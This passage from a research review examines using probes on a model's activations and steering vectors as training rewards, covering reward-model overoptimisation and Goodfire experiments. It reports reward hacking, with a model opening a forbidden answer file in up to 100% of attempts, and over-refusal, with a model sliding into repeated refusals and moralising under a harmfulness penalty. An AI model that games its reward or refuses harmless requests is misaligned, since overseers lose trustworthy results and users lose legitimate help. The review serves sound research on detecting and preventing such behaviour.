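A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, even if its style gives it a high probe score. After 100 steps, the first answer was correct in 61.1% of responses, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training. The second design generated eight attempts per problem and trained the model only on the four with the highest probe scores, using the verifier's score as the reward. It reached 59.8%.

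Neither gain was statistically significant once the two students accounted for repeated attempts at the same problem. There is firmer evidence that accuracy did not collapse. The second design also halved the average number of answers per response, from 1.83 to 0.91. This wasn't purely an improvement, because an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

Multiplying the verifier score by the probe score works here because the verifier is exact. If a model could rewrite its coding tests, a hack would get the full verifier score, and the probe would only affect which hacks received the most reward. Even with an exact verifier, the product gives more reward to correct answers written in a style the probe scores highly.

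Their third design is purely theoretical. It uses the probe as a baseline, which is subtracted from the reward to make updates less noisy. For an attempt y with reward r, a simple version of the update is

update = (r − b) · ∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of the attempt, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and b is the baseline. Here b is the average probe score of the *other* attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't depend on y. Its average contribution is then zero, because

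Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

A probe that overrates a particular style would therefore add noise to the updates without rewarding that style. Even an accurate probe may not reduce noise, since *ABC* (2026) notes that an exact estimate of expected reward isn't guaranteed to do so. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but did not run the comparison. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does train models with a baseline predicted from their own activations, but it keeps updating the predictor as the model changes.

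The project concludes that the less influence a probe has on training, the better the outcome. Its experiments can't establish this, because the only design that collapsed was also the only one with no reward from the verifier. The lack of that reward may have mattered more than the strength of the probe's influence.

### Overoptimisation since 2022

The collapse follows a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in 2022. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the examples used to train smaller reward models. As researchers optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell.

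They measured how far the language model's outputs had moved with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. With d for its square root, the large model's score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β (unrelated to a steering dose) depend on the smaller reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

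Choosing the best of n outputs produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Selection therefore moves outputs away from the original model's distribution slowly as n grows, but it can still move them too far. In the 2022 study, selection and training looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model than at the same KL divergence. Selecting from 16 attempts was probably safe in Countdown because the pressure was mild, and not simply because the model wasn't being trained.

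Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much optimisation a reward model can support. In their theory, which fits their experiments well, the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no further benefit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M. If something similar holds for success directions, one computed from a few hundred attempts could support only mild optimisation, but nobody has tested the formula on activation directions.

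Rewards based on a model's own confidence fail in a similar way. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every such method they tested. They argue that this happens because these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only where its preferences are mostly right. Training on small datasets avoided the decline.

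Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, rewarded models for concentrating probability on fewer words. In two models, this certainty kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell to zero. A more selective version ranked the words in each response by the model's certainty, and rewarded the response only if certainty at several points in the ranking was higher than in most other responses to the same problem. This version kept much of the gain from training, so relying on an internal signal does not always lead to collapse. Qwen3-1.7B ended at an average of 45.3% over 12 benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training.

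### Internal rewards that improved behaviour

The best counterexamples come from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to help train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false statements. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model chose to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, trained to imitate a stronger model that could search the web, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

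The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false statements. Another 35 came from the rest of the response becoming more accurate after corrections were inserted, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations than it did without them.

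The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per response, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. It could still have found misleading text that scored well on the frozen copy. The researchers believe learning to make good corrections was easier than finding such text, but caution that longer training might change this.

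For its later paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Goodfire trained Qwen3.5-9B on a harder version of Countdown. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a forbidden file held the exact target. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When Goodfire subtracted a score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it.

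That last figure overstates arithmetic skill, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model could learn that pattern instead of cheating. A test on chess puzzles is more convincing. After training only on Countdown, the penalised models opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model. They solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles without cheating, up from 26%.

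A gentler method was less reliable in Countdown. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, without penalising them, prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

In another experiment from the same paper, the internal score was the main reward, as in the student project. The score used the difference between mean activations for harmful and safe answers, measured in a frozen copy of the model. In Mistral-7B, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01 while general usefulness stayed at 98% of its original level. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 80%. With longer training, the model produced only moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the researchers avoided by using tests of usefulness and refusal to choose an earlier version.

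| Experiment | Role of the internal score | What else limited the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | Rewarded apparent correctness | Weak penalty for drifting from a reference model | Accuracy collapsed |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, product | Multiplied the verifier's score | Exact verifier | No collapse, no clear gain |
| Prasad and colleagues | Rewarded good corrections | Legibility and staying on topic | Fewer hallucinations |
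| *Shaping & Monitoring*, Countdown | Penalised forbidden actions | Reward for correct answers | Almost no cheating |
| *Shaping & Monitoring*, harmfulness | Penalised harmful answers | Penalty for departing from a teacher model, and early stopping | Less harm, more refusals |

The successful experiments had other rewards or checks against behaviour that satisfied only the internal score. They also used models at least 14 times as large and mostly targeted narrower behaviours, such as opening a forbidden file, which is easier to recognise than correct arithmetic because correct and incorrect arithmetic can look much alike. Wu and Tang's shortcut penalty also combined a specific internal signal with a task reward.

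The Countdown penalty also worked when the researchers read the score on the model being trained, so reading it on a frozen copy can't be the whole explanation. High accuracy isn't enough either, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works as a training penalty. To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to vary them one at a time in the same model.

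### Pressure from tuning a steering vector

Steering with a fixed vector applies much less search pressure than training does. It raises the projection by adding to the activation, so the model doesn't have to find text that raises it. If the vector encodes a preference for stock phrases, steering may produce more of them, but a longer run at the same strength won't lead the model to new ways of raising the grader's score. In the student project, each of the 100 training updates could build on whatever had scored well before.

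Choosing the layer and dose by their scores restores some of this pressure. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 layers and five doses, testing each of the 100 settings on 100 problems, and that steering has no effect. With a true pass rate of 50%, each result has a standard error of 5 points. If the results were independent, the best setting would appear about 12 points better than no steering. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the apparent gain would be smaller, and on average it would disappear on a fresh set of problems.

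Testing on new problems doesn't help if the grader accepts hacks. Suppose one setting solves 55% of tasks and never cheats, while another solves 48% and passes a further 14% by cheating. The second has the higher pass rate, 62%, on both old and new problems. An experimenter who tunes for pass rate would choose it and solve seven percentage points fewer tasks without cheating. Lei and colleagues also tuned the sign of the vector in their robot experiments, which gives the search more options.

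Such a search can exploit the grader only to a limited extent, because choosing one of 100 settings uses at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information about it. A training run with thousands of scored attempts can use far more. This difference may nearly disappear, however, if reinforcement learning adjusts the vector itself.

Vectors trained this way can be very effective, as Sinii and colleagues showed in mathematics. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors trained for an image generator achieved larger gains than full training on both rewards tested. One reward, PickScore, is itself a proxy because it is a learned model of which images people prefer. Keeping a model's weights fixed may therefore offer little protection against gaming of the reward if training can adjust the vector freely, though neither study tested for gaming directly.
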